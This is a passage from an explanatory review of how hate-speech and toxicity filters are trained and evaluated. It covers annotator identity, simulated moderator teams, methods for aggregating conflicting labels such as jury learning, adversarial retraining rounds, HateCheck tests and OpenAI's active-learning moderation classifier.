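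All the text in this study, including the conversations, was machine-generated, and every annotator lived in the same country. Agreement was also modest. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree, ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women. Each post had three in-group ratings, so replacing one annotator could easily change the verdict. Two trios from the same group would therefore also disagree on a fair number of posts, and this kind of disagreement must account for some of the 27.5%. Still, the two sides' ratings differed by more than chance would explain (p < 0.01).

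### Whose votes protect whom

In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) asked who benefits when a particular set of people decides which comments, on any subject, stay up. They used part of the data that Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had collected for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021). In that part, 16,221 Americans rated 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with about five ratings per comment. Each person scored a comment's toxicity from 0 to 4, then said that it should stay, that it should go, or that the decision depended on the context.

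On comments where people disagreed, and with other traits held equal, women voted for removal 33% of the time and men 30%. Asian respondents voted for removal 39% of the time, Black respondents 35% and Hispanic respondents 33%, all more often than White respondents. Lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents voted for removal 33% of the time and others 31%.

Chen and Lee used these votes to simulate teams of moderators:

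1. They choose a make-up for the team, such as 30% women, and weight the respondents so that their other traits still match a reference population.
2. They draw 20 people and gather every comment that at least one of them rated, roughly 600 comments.
3. For each comment, they pick one team member who rated it at random. If that person voted for removal, the comment goes.
4. They average each user group's own toxicity ratings, first over all the comments and then over those that remain. The percentage fall is that group's protection.
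5. They repeat this 2,000 times with new teams.

For example, if LGB users rate two comments at 3 and eight at 0.5, the average is 1.0. If the moderator removes one of the two worst, the average of the other nine is 0.78, so LGB users get 22% protection. If the moderator instead removes one of the eight mild comments, the average rises to 1.06, so a team can remove many comments and still protect a group badly.

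As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, women's protection fell from 22.5% to 12%. A team matched to surveyed Reddit moderators, about three quarters of whom are men, gave women 12.1% protection and men 15.0%. A team matched to the US population gave women 17.5% and men 14.9%.

Proportional representation did much less for LGB and Black users. Chen and Lee tried four realistic teams, including the one that matched the population. These teams gave LGB users between 9.3% and 11.4% protection, and other users between 14% and 18%. Black users got between 10.6% and 13.5%, consistently the lowest of the four racial groups. LGB users got as much protection as other users only when about 40% of the team was LGB.

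Group size explains only part of this. About 6% of the reference population is LGB, so on a team that matches the population, an LGB moderator decides only about one comment in 17. But Asian users got more protection (16.7%) than Black users, even though Asian people are less than 4% of that population and Black people are 15%.

In Chen and Lee's supplementary results, Black and LGB respondents rated the same comments as more toxic than others did, by about 0.3 points on the five-step scale. But as their own ratings rose, their votes for removal rose less steeply than other people's. For women and Asian respondents, the votes rose more steeply. This suggests that part of what Chen and Lee call under-protection comes from Black and LGB people's own willingness to leave up comments they find toxic. They might distrust removal because it so often affects their own posts, or they might be used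 to such comments, but we can't tell which from the data. Chen and Lee put more weight on outsiders not removing what these groups find most toxic.

The data also has a weakness in that only 48% of the comments had a rating from any Black respondent, and only 12% had one from a Hispanic respondent. These figures imply that 87% of Hispanic ratings, 59% of Black ratings and under 1% of White ratings were the only rating from that group on the comment.

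When a Hispanic moderator decides on a comment, its Hispanic toxicity score is usually that moderator's own rating. People's votes match their own ratings more closely than they match a stranger's, so some benefit from having moderators of one's own group would appear even if every group had the same standards. This may help explain why Hispanic users got 26.6% protection from the team that matched the population, far more than any other group.

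Chen and Lee repeated the simulation with panels of up to 20 moderators per comment, using a model to predict votes people had not cast, and found the same pattern. When three votes out of five decided the outcome, Black users were less protected than White users until about 60% of the moderator pool was Black. But they had adjusted the predicted votes to match the recorded link between each group's ratings and its votes, so this check has some of the same weakness. The respondents also weren't professional moderators, and the simulation removes comments directly instead of training a classifier on the votes.

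### Flagging too much and removing too little

The two studies seem to conflict. Suvarna and colleagues found that outsiders called too many posts about Black and LGBTQ+ people toxic, while Chen and Lee found that outsiders left up too much of what Black and LGB people find toxic.

The two studies measured different things. Suvarna's annotators judged whether a statement about a group was toxic to that group, so annotators outside the group had to guess how its members would feel. Chen and Lee's respondents gave their own reactions to comments that could be about anyone, so a Black respondent's high rating might be for an insult to immigrants or to a football fan.

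Both findings can also be true of the same moderator. In the ten-comment example, a nervous straight moderator might remove a harmless comment because it contains the word "lesbian" and leave up a veiled insult that LGB users rated 3. Suvarna and colleagues would count one amplified harm and one missed harm. By Chen and Lee's measure, the average toxicity for LGB users would rise from 1.0 to 1.06. The main problem is that this moderator can't tell the harmless comment from the insult, though a more lenient moderator might avoid the first mistake and a stricter one the second.

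Chen and Lee define protection only by the comments that remain, so a team isn't penalized for the harm done by removing a valuable post. They cite Lee, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), who found that both users and algorithms disproportionately flag posts about personal experiences of racism, and that seeing such posts suppressed reduces Black users' sense of belonging.

### A pilot in India

The Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative, tried a different way of choosing annotators in a pilot on political hate speech in India, described in *Crowdsourcing annotations for harmful content classifiers* (Chakraborti, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024). Platforms currently train their filters on private datasets, using definitions that outsiders can't inspect. The project proposes that all platforms in a region share one dataset, labelled by a representative sample of the public.

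Its annotators choose an action instead of a category. They can remove a post, show it to fewer people, leave it alone or show it to more people. These options are meant to make them weigh free speech against harm every time. The law takes precedence where it already requires removal.

In one part of the pilot, 17 people labelled 333 tweets connected with the 2019 national election, with at least 11 labels per tweet. Most annotators found 15 of the tweets unclassifiable. The annotators were unanimous on 39 of the other 318, or 12%. On 109 tweets, about a third, at least one person wanted to remove what another wanted to promote. This kind of disagreement was more common with memes from the 2024 election, occurring among 20 annotators on 207 of 346 memes, or 60%.

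The team then trained three small language models on an existing collection of Indian hate speech and on the pilot's own labels. The best model chose the right action for 78% of the tweets held back for testing. That is encouraging for so little data, but the right action is hard to define when 17 people disagree about a tweet. In the longer term, the project plans to have the classifier predict the spread of opinion, which is one of several ways to handle conflicting labels.

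The pilot's annotators were not a representative sample, and the team presents the study as a trial of its tools. Twelve of the 17 were men, ten came from West Bengal, and all had a university degree or were studying for one. Fourteen were Hindu, two Muslim and one Christian. Chakraborti and colleagues describe growing religious tension in West Bengal, fed by online content. If a majority of this panel decided what to remove, the two Muslim annotators would seldom affect the result, and a larger panel with the same proportions would have the same problem.

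Lists of vulnerable groups made for one place don't work well in others either. The Shorenstein Center's *Ethical Scaling* (2022) reports a question from an Indian fact-checker about the state of Kerala, where right-wing supporters are a minority and members of the communist party often attack them online. The fact-checker asked whether those attacks should count as speech against a minority group. Someone who knows Kerala has to answer that before anyone can recruit in-group annotators.

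*The Uli Dataset* (2023), also from India, covers gendered abuse and bases its labels on the lived experience of that abuse. This seems to suit the subject better than taking labels from a cross-section of the public, about half of whom would be men. A cross-section is easier to defend for political speech, because every side has a stake in what stays up.

### How much identity explains

Recruiting labelers by identity has little point if identity barely affects how they label, and several findings suggest that it explains only a small part of the variation. In Chen and Lee's data, women and men differed by 3 points in how often they voted for removal. The 0.3-point difference in Black respondents' toxicity ratings is about a quarter of the standard deviation of all ratings. Krippendorff's alpha for the removal votes was only 0.14, so individuals disagreed a great deal. Suvarna and colleagues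 cite a 2018 paper by Salminen and colleagues with a similar result in its title, "Online hate interpretation varies by country, but more by individual".

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) built a model that predicts how a particular annotator will rate a text. The model did about as well with only the annotator's race, opinion of toxic content online and use of social media as it did with full demographic information.

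*Who and What?* (2026) divided its data in three ways to see which effects would recur. Only two annotator characteristics had an independent effect every time: whether people were fine with seeing the post, and whether they thought it should be removed. This weakens demographic explanations less than it appears to, because both answers come close to restating the toxicity rating, and neither explains why one person is fine with a post that upsets another.

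According to *D3CODE* (2024), Orlikowski and colleagues extended a model to capture the perspectives of different groups of annotators, and then argued against modelling annotators by group.

There is a good case that group membership is a poor predictor of how one person will label a comment. Small group differences still matter when choosing a pool of annotators, because they don't cancel out. If a developer hires 1,000 annotators instead of ten, their individual quirks largely average out, but errors remain where nearly all of them fail to recognize something. Averages over ordinary comments can also hide large differences on a few, such as those with reclaimed slurs. So it makes sense to recruit in-group annotators for posts about their group, and to ask them about their opinions and experience as well, without expecting any one of them to represent the rest.

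### What the work asks of annotators

Even a careful study can recruit annotators who don't represent the range of people in their group. In ModelCitizens, 90% of the Jewish in-group annotators were men and all were White, while 97% of the Black annotators were Christian. Suvarna and colleagues acknowledge that a group's combined score hides the range of views within it and the effects of belonging to several groups at once. They suggest covering more groups and their intersections, though narrower categories leave fewer people to recruit.

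Labelling can also be difficult for members of the group concerned. Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, studied how people label anti-autistic language on Reddit. Some sentences are hard to judge out of context. In one example, only the surrounding sentences show that the writer is alluding to the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. Rizvi also checked whether annotators agreed with their own earlier labels, and took the results as evidence that the task is difficult. The project gave annotators an orientation and a glossary, and the annotators simplified the labelling scheme in a joint design session.

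In-group annotators also have to read abuse aimed at people like them. The average ModelCitizens annotator gave about 50 ratings. Suvarna and colleagues put warnings before the task and supplied a guide to mental health resources, but they report no measure of how the annotators fared. The Indian pilot let people skip tweets they didn't want to label, though not memes. Letting people skip is humane, but it can distort the labels if the people a post hurts most decline to rate it and the ratings come from those it hurts less.

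Developers can also reduce the strain on in-group annotators by showing them fewer posts. The model by Fleisig and colleagues flags texts on which the targeted group probably disagrees with the majority, so a developer could send these annotators only those texts. It predicted the targeted group's average ratings 22% better than a baseline. The model has to learn from real ratings, so some people must still read and rate posts first, and it will miss disagreements unlike those in its training data.

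ModelCitizens paid annotators at least $16 an hour, or a little under $7 for a typical 25-minute session. The payment gives them no say in what anyone builds with their labels or what the resulting filter is for. Suvarna and colleagues warn that bad actors could use the dataset against the communities that helped make it. Rizvi's dataset has a list of prohibited and restricted uses, and researchers must request approval to get it.

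## How conflicting labels are combined

When several people disagree about how to label a comment, developers usually combine their labels into one for the model to learn from, which is called aggregation. Suppose five people label a comment that contains a veiled insult to lesbians. The two lesbians among them call it toxic, and the other three see nothing wrong with it. A developer can pass this 3–2 split to a model in at least four ways.

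| Method | What the model learns from | What happens to the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Acceptable" | It stays up |
| Soft label | 60% acceptable, 40% toxic | It stays up unless the threshold is below 0.4 |
| One prediction per annotator | Three separate "acceptable" votes and two "toxic" votes | It stays up if all the predictions count equally |
| Jury | The five votes and who cast them | It depends on who gets a seat |

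### Hard and soft labels

Majority vote produces a hard label, so this comment gets the same label as one that all five people found acceptable. *The Consensus Trap*, a 2026 review, describes majority voting as a primary site of demographic discrimination. Whether it discriminates depends on who the annotators are, though. If three of the five had been lesbians, majority vote would probably have removed the comment.

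A soft label keeps the proportions. The difference matters during training, when an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far a prediction is from its target. If q is the model's estimate of the probability that the comment is toxic, the usual loss (cross-entropy) is

hard label: −ln(1 − q)

soft label: −0.4 ln q − 0.6 ln(1 − q)

The hard-label loss is lowest when the model's estimate q is 0, and the soft-label loss is lowest when q is 0.4. Lowering q from 0.4 to 0.1 cuts the hard-label loss from 0.51 to 0.11 but raises the soft-label loss from 0.67 to 0.98. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that hard labels therefore force models into false confidence about ambiguous examples.

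Developers can get an effect similar to that of soft labels without calculating proportions. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes a method that draws one vote at random for each example every time the model goes through the data. If 40% of the votes on an example are "toxic", the model is trained on that label about 40% of the time, and on average the training objective is the same as with the soft label.

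Neither version gives the model information about who objected. A publisher could lower the threshold to 0.3 to catch the insult, but the filter would then also block a harmless post containing a reclaimed slur if two of five heterosexual annotators had disliked it.

The evidence for soft labels is mixed. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged whether each comment was sexist, and disagreed on 34% of them. The researchers trained two Arabic language models on majority labels, on soft labels and on each annotator's separate labels. The average macro-F1, which gives the sexist and non-sexist categories equal weight, was between 0.751 and 0.755 for all three methods.

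They also measured how closely the predictions matched the split of votes, using the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences across the categories. For the comment about lesbians, a prediction of 40% toxic would have a distance of 0, and a prediction of 100% acceptable would have a distance of 0.8. The average distance was 0.508 with hard labels, 0.486 with soft labels and 0.470 with separate labels. But soft labels mainly changed where the models did well. In seven of eight comparisons they brought predictions closer to the annotators on disputed comments, and in six they moved predictions further away on unanimous ones, as would happen if a model became less sure about everything.

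*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes more favorable results from a 2025 study, in which soft labels and training on each vote separately both beat more complex methods. It also points out that such measures test whether a model's spread of answers resembles people's, not whether it makes good decisions.

### One output per annotator

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) argue that majority vote makes labels inconsistent. If different annotators label two posts containing the same phrase, one majority may call it hateful and the other may not, even though every individual is consistent. A model trained on the majority labels then learns from both conflicting labels.

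Their alternative has a shared encoder, which turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, and a separate output layer, or head, for each annotator. The loss for a post with five votes is the sum of five hard-label losses, one from the head of each annotator who voted. Because training on every vote also adjusts the encoder, a head can benefit from posts that its annotator never saw.

They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts as hate speech or not, with about three labels per post. They took the majority vote of the heads as the final answer.

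| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.5% | 68.8% | 57.3 |
| A separate model for each annotator | 64.0% | 46.1% | 53.5 |
| Shared encoder, one head per annotator | 59.0% | 60.0% | 59.5 |

The shared model had the best F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that were right) and recall (the share of hateful posts that the model caught). It took only about two minutes longer to train than the majority model. But it missed 40% of the hateful posts, compared with 31% for the majority model, so a publisher who worries most about missed abuse might not want it.

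The method works less well when annotators have labelled few examples. On a collection of Reddit posts with 82 annotators, it beat the majority model for only two of six emotions. After the researchers removed the 29 annotators who had labelled the fewest posts, it did better than the majority model for four, though the ranges of results still overlapped.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by grouping annotators who tend to agree and giving each group one head. The paper compares methods on 40 datasets in 18 languages, most of them African. A version with a shared encoder did best on 18 of the datasets, and majority vote did best on three. Some margins are suspiciously large. For sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin, the best grouped model scored 71.8 and majority vote scored 23.5. A classifier that called every post negative would also score about 23.5,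 so the majority-vote model had probably learned almost nothing.

These studies mostly measured success by agreement with the majority label. If the five heads in the example reproduce their annotators' labels perfectly and count equally, the insult still stays up by three votes to two. On Gab, the vote on each post counted all 18 heads, including those modeling annotators who had never seen the post. Modeling annotators separately helps a minority only if someone then uses the separate predictions for something other than an equal vote.

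Posts could be sent to a human moderator when the heads disagree. In the Gab study, the variance among the heads, which can't exceed 0.25, averaged 0.049 when the model was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. Bazaid and Zubiaga's results are less encouraging. Given one disputed and one unanimous comment, their best model would pick out the disputed one 67% of the time, compared with 59% for a simple model based on word counts. The Gab model was nearly always certain about the harmless posts it correctly passed, and these easy cases may explain much of its apparent success.

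Predicting what a particular person will say is also hard. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to predict annotators' answers about matters such as sarcasm and irony. The three teams that best predicted the overall split of votes first predicted each annotator's answer. But on irony, only the winning team clearly beat always guessing the most common answer, with errors on 28.9% of votes instead of 31.6%. Its language model predicted much better when it was given an annotator's earlier labels, but demographic information hardly helped. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results are little evidence of how well these methods would predict new annotators.

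### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a classifier's operator choose whose predicted votes count. The operator fills 12 jury seats by describing the jurors, for example six women and six men, or four Black women and eight people of any background. Each juror is a simulated version of someone who labelled the training data.

The model predicts the toxicity rating, from 0 to 4, that an individual annotator would give a comment. It bases this prediction on information about the text, the annotator and the groups to which the annotator belongs. Training minimizes the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. The system draws 100 juries that fit the operator's description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of the 100 averages. In their tests, the researchers counted a median of 1 ("slightly toxic")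 or more as toxic.

They used the collection from which Chen and Lee later took their data. The average error in predicting a person's rating was 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that makes one prediction per comment. The improvement was largest where the ordinary classifier did worst. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65, and for Asian annotators from 0.83 to 0.62. A version given people's groups but not their individual identities had an error of 0.81, so about two thirds of the improvement came from adding individual identities.

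Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyze 16 of them. The moderators gave non-White jurors 2.9 times the share they had among the original annotators. These juries changed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions, and the changes tended to involve more divisive comments. This shows that it matters who is on the jury, but not that the new decisions were better. Some decisions may also have changed simply because the jury system is a different model.

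Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, compared jury learning with their own model and several others on five datasets. Jury learning often came second, but it did much worse on the toxicity dataset, which Gordon and colleagues had also used. A likely reason is that about 60% of the annotators in that test had not appeared in training, against 8% to 15% in the other four. The model has little information about people whose ratings were not in its training data. This matters less when all the jurors come from the training data, as Gordon and colleagues intended, but it makes it harder to add new people to the pool.

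### What an average score hides

If a filter matches the majority label on every one of 1,000 comments, its accuracy against those labels is 100%, and a developer who sees only that figure has no reason to look for a problem. But if annotators are unanimous on 900 of the comments and split on the other 100 the same way they did on the insult to lesbians, the filter's accuracy is 96% against all 5,000 individual votes and 90% against the votes of the two lesbian annotators. On the 100 comments that only those two find toxic, its accuracy by their votes is zero.

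Real classifiers also score worse when tested against individual labels. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier research in which a toxicity classifier scored a random toxic comment above a random acceptable one 95% of the time using majority labels, but 73% of the time when labels from outside the majority also counted.

An average score can also make quite different models look alike. On the Arabic comments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had a macro-F1 of 0.80, and the better of the two smaller models had 0.77. Most of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were false alarms, often about religious advice on modest dress that the annotators didn't consider sexist, while the smaller models more often missed implied sexism. On the Moroccan comments, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed at least 83% of the time with each of the two annotators who called more than half of the comments sexist, and 73% of the time with the third, who called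 35% sexist. A publisher who simply uses such a model's labels may be favoring some people's standards without having chosen them.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied conflicting labels in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three annotators had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, 43% of the disagreements were only about whether a post was hate speech or offensive. The researchers trained three versions of BERT and compared their accuracy.

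| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One head per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Disputed posts with the label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |

Overall accuracy was almost identical, but all three versions did far worse on disputed posts, and the version with separate heads had the widest gap. But when that version misclassified a post in dispute between "hate speech" and "offensive", its average confidence was only 50%, compared with 71% for the model trained on majority labels.

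### Is annotation the remedy?

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training can't solve the problem and that the way people annotate must change. They recommend using a graded scale of harm instead of separate categories, and choosing annotators from the communities the posts are about.

Their accuracy figures don't prove this, because accuracy is measured against the majority label even on disputed posts. If there were only two labels and 60% of the public would call a post hateful, three random annotators would split 2–1 in favor of "hateful" with a probability of 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43%, and 2–1 against it with a probability of 3 × 0.4² × 0.6, or 29%. So when such a post is disputed, the majority label is "hateful" only 60% of the time. A model that always predicted the public's majority view would still score just 60% on these posts. HateXplain has three labels and its posts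 vary in how divisive they are, so its limit will be different. But 58% may be closer to the best possible score than it looks, and we can't tell how close with only three annotators per post.

A model that adopted a minority's view would also score lower. One of the study's results avoids this problem. On disputed posts, the prediction matched a dissenting annotator 29% of the time with majority labels and 31% with either alternative. This is better evidence that the two alternatives, as the study used them, do little for people who were outvoted.

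This result isn't evidence against every method. The version with separate heads averaged the predictions of 106 heads, which Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge can erase the dissent the heads had learned. They didn't try jury learning, because HateXplain has no demographic information about its annotators.

There is evidence that these disagreements weren't just careless mistakes. HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. Pairs who chose different labels highlighted about as many of the same words as pairs who agreed, so they seem to have noticed the same things but applied different thresholds. Because each annotator labeled an item only once, we can't tell whether they would choose the same label again. In the Arabic study, annotators who saw 96 comments a second time in a later batch repeated their own label 93% of the time, which suggests that much of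 the disagreement there was stable.

A graded scale might show how strongly people object, but it doesn't prevent disagreement, and someone still has to choose a cut-off. Annotators in Gordon and colleagues' data used a five-point scale, and they still disagreed 36% of the time after the researchers converted their ratings to toxic or non-toxic. Annotators in ModelCitizens also used a five-point scale and still disagreed.

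Annotation limits what developers can do later. If a dataset has only majority labels, they can't recover the two dissenting votes on the insult. If it has the votes but not who cast them, they can't choose a jury by its members' backgrounds. This is a good reason to collect and keep both, with the annotators' consent. Once a dataset has both, changes to training or to the final decision may still help.

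### What the operator still has to decide

If all lesbian jurors would find the insult toxic and nobody else would, a 12-person jury with five lesbians leaves it up by majority vote, and one with seven removes it. The jury system can search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, which here is giving lesbians two more seats. The operator can use this search to see how much the verdict depends on the jury's makeup, but not to determine how many seats lesbians should have.

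In Chen and Lee's simulations, proportional representation among moderators left lesbian, gay and bisexual users less protected than others. Closing the gap took a share of moderators equal to about five seats on a 12-person jury. But if the jury decides by majority, the other seven members can outvote those five every time, so the operator has to choose the voting rule as well as who sits on the jury.

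The operator also has to decide which characteristics matter. Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022) gives the example of a parents' forum whose moderator might want eight parents on the jury. The jury can also vary by subject, and Gordon and colleagues show a simple rule that gives six seats to women when a post contains "#metoo" and six to Black jurors when it contains "#blm". Veiled insults usually don't include a hashtag, so a rule like this could miss the comments for which a special jury would be most useful.

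The system won't form a jury when too few annotators in the data fit a juror description, and Gordon and colleagues had to drop about 4% of the moderators' descriptions for this reason. Collecting more personal details would allow more precise juries, but it would also increase the harm to annotators if facts such as their sexual orientation leaked.

An operator could also fill the jury with racists. Gordon and colleagues suggest publishing a jury's composition so that the people it affects can object, much as lawyers in American courts can challenge the removal of a juror. They also warn that a platform might use its jury to avoid blame for unpopular decisions. The simulated jurors can't share responsibility for those decisions, since the people they are modeled on may have rated only 20 comments and never see the ones the jury removes in their name.

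## Repeated rounds of human testing and retraining

Simulated jurors may misread kinds of comments that are missing from the training data, no matter how an operator fills the jury. If the data contains no veiled insults to lesbians, even an all-lesbian jury could let them through. Some developers therefore ask people to find comments that the trained filter gets wrong. They retrain the filter on those comments, then ask people to find mistakes in the new version.

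### One round, step by step

The idea comes from contests in writing secure software, in which some teams build programs and others try to break them. With a comment filter, a round usually goes like this:

1. Reviewers write comments, or rework real ones, that they expect the current filter to get wrong. They see its answer at once and can try again.
2. Other people check the labels, and the organizers drop or correct comments on which the checkers disagree.
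3. The developers add the comments to the training data, sometimes in many copies so that the old examples don't swamp the new ones.
4. They retrain the filter and test it on comments that they kept back.
5. The next round starts with the retrained filter, so the reviewers have to find new weaknesses.

Researchers call this adversarial data collection, because the reviewers try to make the model fail. It reduces bias only if the reviewers look for mistakes that affect some groups more than others, such as flagging harmless comments because they mention a religion.

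### Four rounds against a hate speech filter

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) began with a model trained on 468,928 posts from 11 public collections. Over about four months, 20 trained annotators produced 41,255 new entries, 54% of them hateful. The team defined hate as abuse aimed at group characteristics such as religion or sexual orientation.

The annotators' instructions changed each round. In the first round, they relied on their own ideas. In the second, they received a list of known weaknesses, and they made half of the entries by slightly editing existing ones to reverse the label, for example by redirecting an attack from Black people to the local council. For the third and fourth rounds, they also wrote entries inspired by real hateful posts. In the fourth, each annotator focused on a particular group and looked for attacks on it and for harmless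 discussions of it that were hard to classify.

| Round | New entries | Entries the current model got wrong | Current model's F1 on the round's test entries | Fourth model's F1 on the same entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 54.7% | 44.8 | 92.0 |
| 2 | 9,996 | 34.3% | 66.1 | 78.0 |
| 3 | 9,950 | 27.8% | 77.0 | 75.9 |
| 4 | 10,152 | 27.7% | 76.0 | 76.0 |

The F1 scores give hateful and harmless entries equal weight. The "current" model in each row had not trained on that round's entries. The fourth model had trained on the first three rounds, which is partly why it scored so well on round one.

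The annotators fooled the first model with more than half of their entries and the fourth with little more than a quarter. The rate hardly changed in the last round, but the annotators had become more skilled by then, so the model may still have improved somewhat.

The first retraining did not improve performance on the harder entries that came later. On the third round's entries, the second model scored 62.9 and the original 66.1. Most of the improvement came after round 2. A model trained on that round's entries alone scored 77.4 on round 3 and 74.9 on round 4, about as well as the fourth model. In round 2, the annotators received the list of weaknesses and began making label-reversing edits. The change of instructions may therefore have mattered more than the number of rounds, though the study didn't test the two separately.

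Some kinds of hate remained hard to classify. Over the rounds in which annotators recorded the type, the models got 18% of threats wrong, but 46% of the subtler entries that the team called animosity. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, also fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth, so some of the remaining "errors" were probably entries on which reasonable people differ.

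### Tests that name the failure

A developer can't tell from an error rate what to repair. A functional test, another idea from software engineering, is a set of short cases that all check one behavior and have the same correct label. A filter that allows "I hate pizza" but flags "No Muslim deserves to die" has a problem with negation, so a developer can collect examples of negation.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, built 29 such tests with 3,728 cases. Eighteen tests contain different expressions of hate, and the other 11 contain harmless comments that resemble hate. To choose which behaviors to test, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organizations that monitor online hate or support its victims. Most interviewees had experienced online hate themselves. Several worried that filters remove posts that quote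 abuse to object to it, so two tests cover this kind of reply, known as counter speech.

Ten annotators checked the labels, and the team dropped 173 cases because the labels on them, or on other cases built from the same templates, were not clear enough. The team also left out humor because the interviewees and earlier research didn't agree on when a joke is hateful. HateCheck therefore covers only cases with a generally accepted answer, and it can't be used to settle a disagreement like the one over the insult to lesbians.

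Perspective's results from December 2020 show what an average can conceal. Röttger and colleagues used its score for attacks on identity and counted anything above 0.5 as hateful. It was right on 76.6% of all cases, but the results varied enormously by test:

| Type of case | Correct label | Perspective was right |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threat to a group | Hateful | 100.0% |
| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 66.0% |
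| Neutral mention of a group | Harmless | 84.1% |
| Reclaimed slur | Harmless | 28.4% |
| Counter speech that quotes hate | Harmless | 15.6% |
| Rejection of a hateful idea ("No … deserves to die") | Harmless | 3.8% |

The team also compared cases that were identical except for the group they mentioned. Perspective's accuracy was similar for all seven groups, between 79.6% and 80.8%. It could still disadvantage members of these groups, because it flagged most reclaimed slurs and most replies to abuse, which they have more reason than others to write. One of the team's own models had a more obvious fault, with 34.9% accuracy on cases about women and at least 69% on cases about every other group.

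When Vidgen and colleagues ran HateCheck on their models, accuracy rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the fourth. The second model correctly classified 91% of the hateful cases but only 67% of the harmless ones, a lower share of harmless cases than the first model had. The fourth model correctly classified 95% of the hateful cases and 93% of the harmless ones.

That final score probably overstates how well the method works. The list of weaknesses that annotators received in round 2 overlaps with what HateCheck tests, as Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge, and two of the researchers worked on both projects. The list's 12 kinds of harmless comment don't include reclaimed slurs. HateCheck has 81 reclaimed slurs among its 1,165 harmless cases, so a model could misclassify all 81 and still score 93% on the harmless cases. The fourth model may have handled reclaimed slurs well, but we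 can't tell from the total score.

Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a filter lacks one particular weakness. The tests also miss more when they are adapted to other languages. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) describes a version in ten languages, with 36,582 cases written by native speakers. But *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) explains that this version omits reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. A developer who relies on it would have to ask speakers of each language which harmless uses of hostile words to test instead.

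### Rounds on a company's own traffic

A company that runs a filter has plenty of real text to label, but very little of it is abusive. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the classifier for its moderation service. Only 0.17% of randomly chosen user texts were hateful, so a person would have to read nearly 600, on average, to find one.

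OpenAI used active learning, in which the current model helps choose what people label next. The model scored a large random sample of user text, and the system then drew texts from the sample in three ways:

- Some came at random, so that part of the training data still resembled ordinary use.
- Some had high scores, which made them likely violations.
- Others had scores close to 0.5, where the model was least certain.

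People labelled the selection, the team retrained the model, and the process began again.

To test active learning, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds, each time choosing about 2,000 texts from 500,000. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning belonged to at least one unwanted category, such as hate, violence or sexual content, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. The share of hateful texts rose from 0.17% to 3.09%. After three rounds, the model did better in every category than one trained on random selections.

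This should also be a good way to find false positives, since harmless texts that the filter wrongly flags have high scores. It is much worse at finding abuse to which the filter gives very low scores. Reviewers see such texts only if they come up in the random draw, and 2,000 random texts would contain three or four hateful ones of any kind. Reviewers who know veiled insults from experience can write examples themselves instead of waiting for them to appear in the sample.

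OpenAI's staff also tested each new version before release and used what they found to develop the next one. They discovered that the "#" sign raised a text's hate score, probably because many hateful training examples were tweets. The word "black" had a similar effect, even in sentences about cats. An earlier version had classified the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence.

To fix this, the team generated 69,000 artificial examples from templates, in which the same unflattering description applied either to a group of people or to an object. The model then had to learn that neither the group's name nor the insult was enough by itself to make a text hateful. On hateful user text, the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of detection that is 1 for a perfect model, rose from 0.417 to 0.551. Adding 60,000 labelled user texts from the setting where the filter would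 be used produced a larger gain, to 0.843.

Markov and colleagues tried to correct the bias with balanced examples but report that they "could not fully eliminate the issue". The classifier may still give text a higher hate score if it contains "gay", and a higher score for sexual content if it contains "her". Their detection scores don't separate errors by group, so we can't tell how much the balanced examples narrowed the gap between groups.

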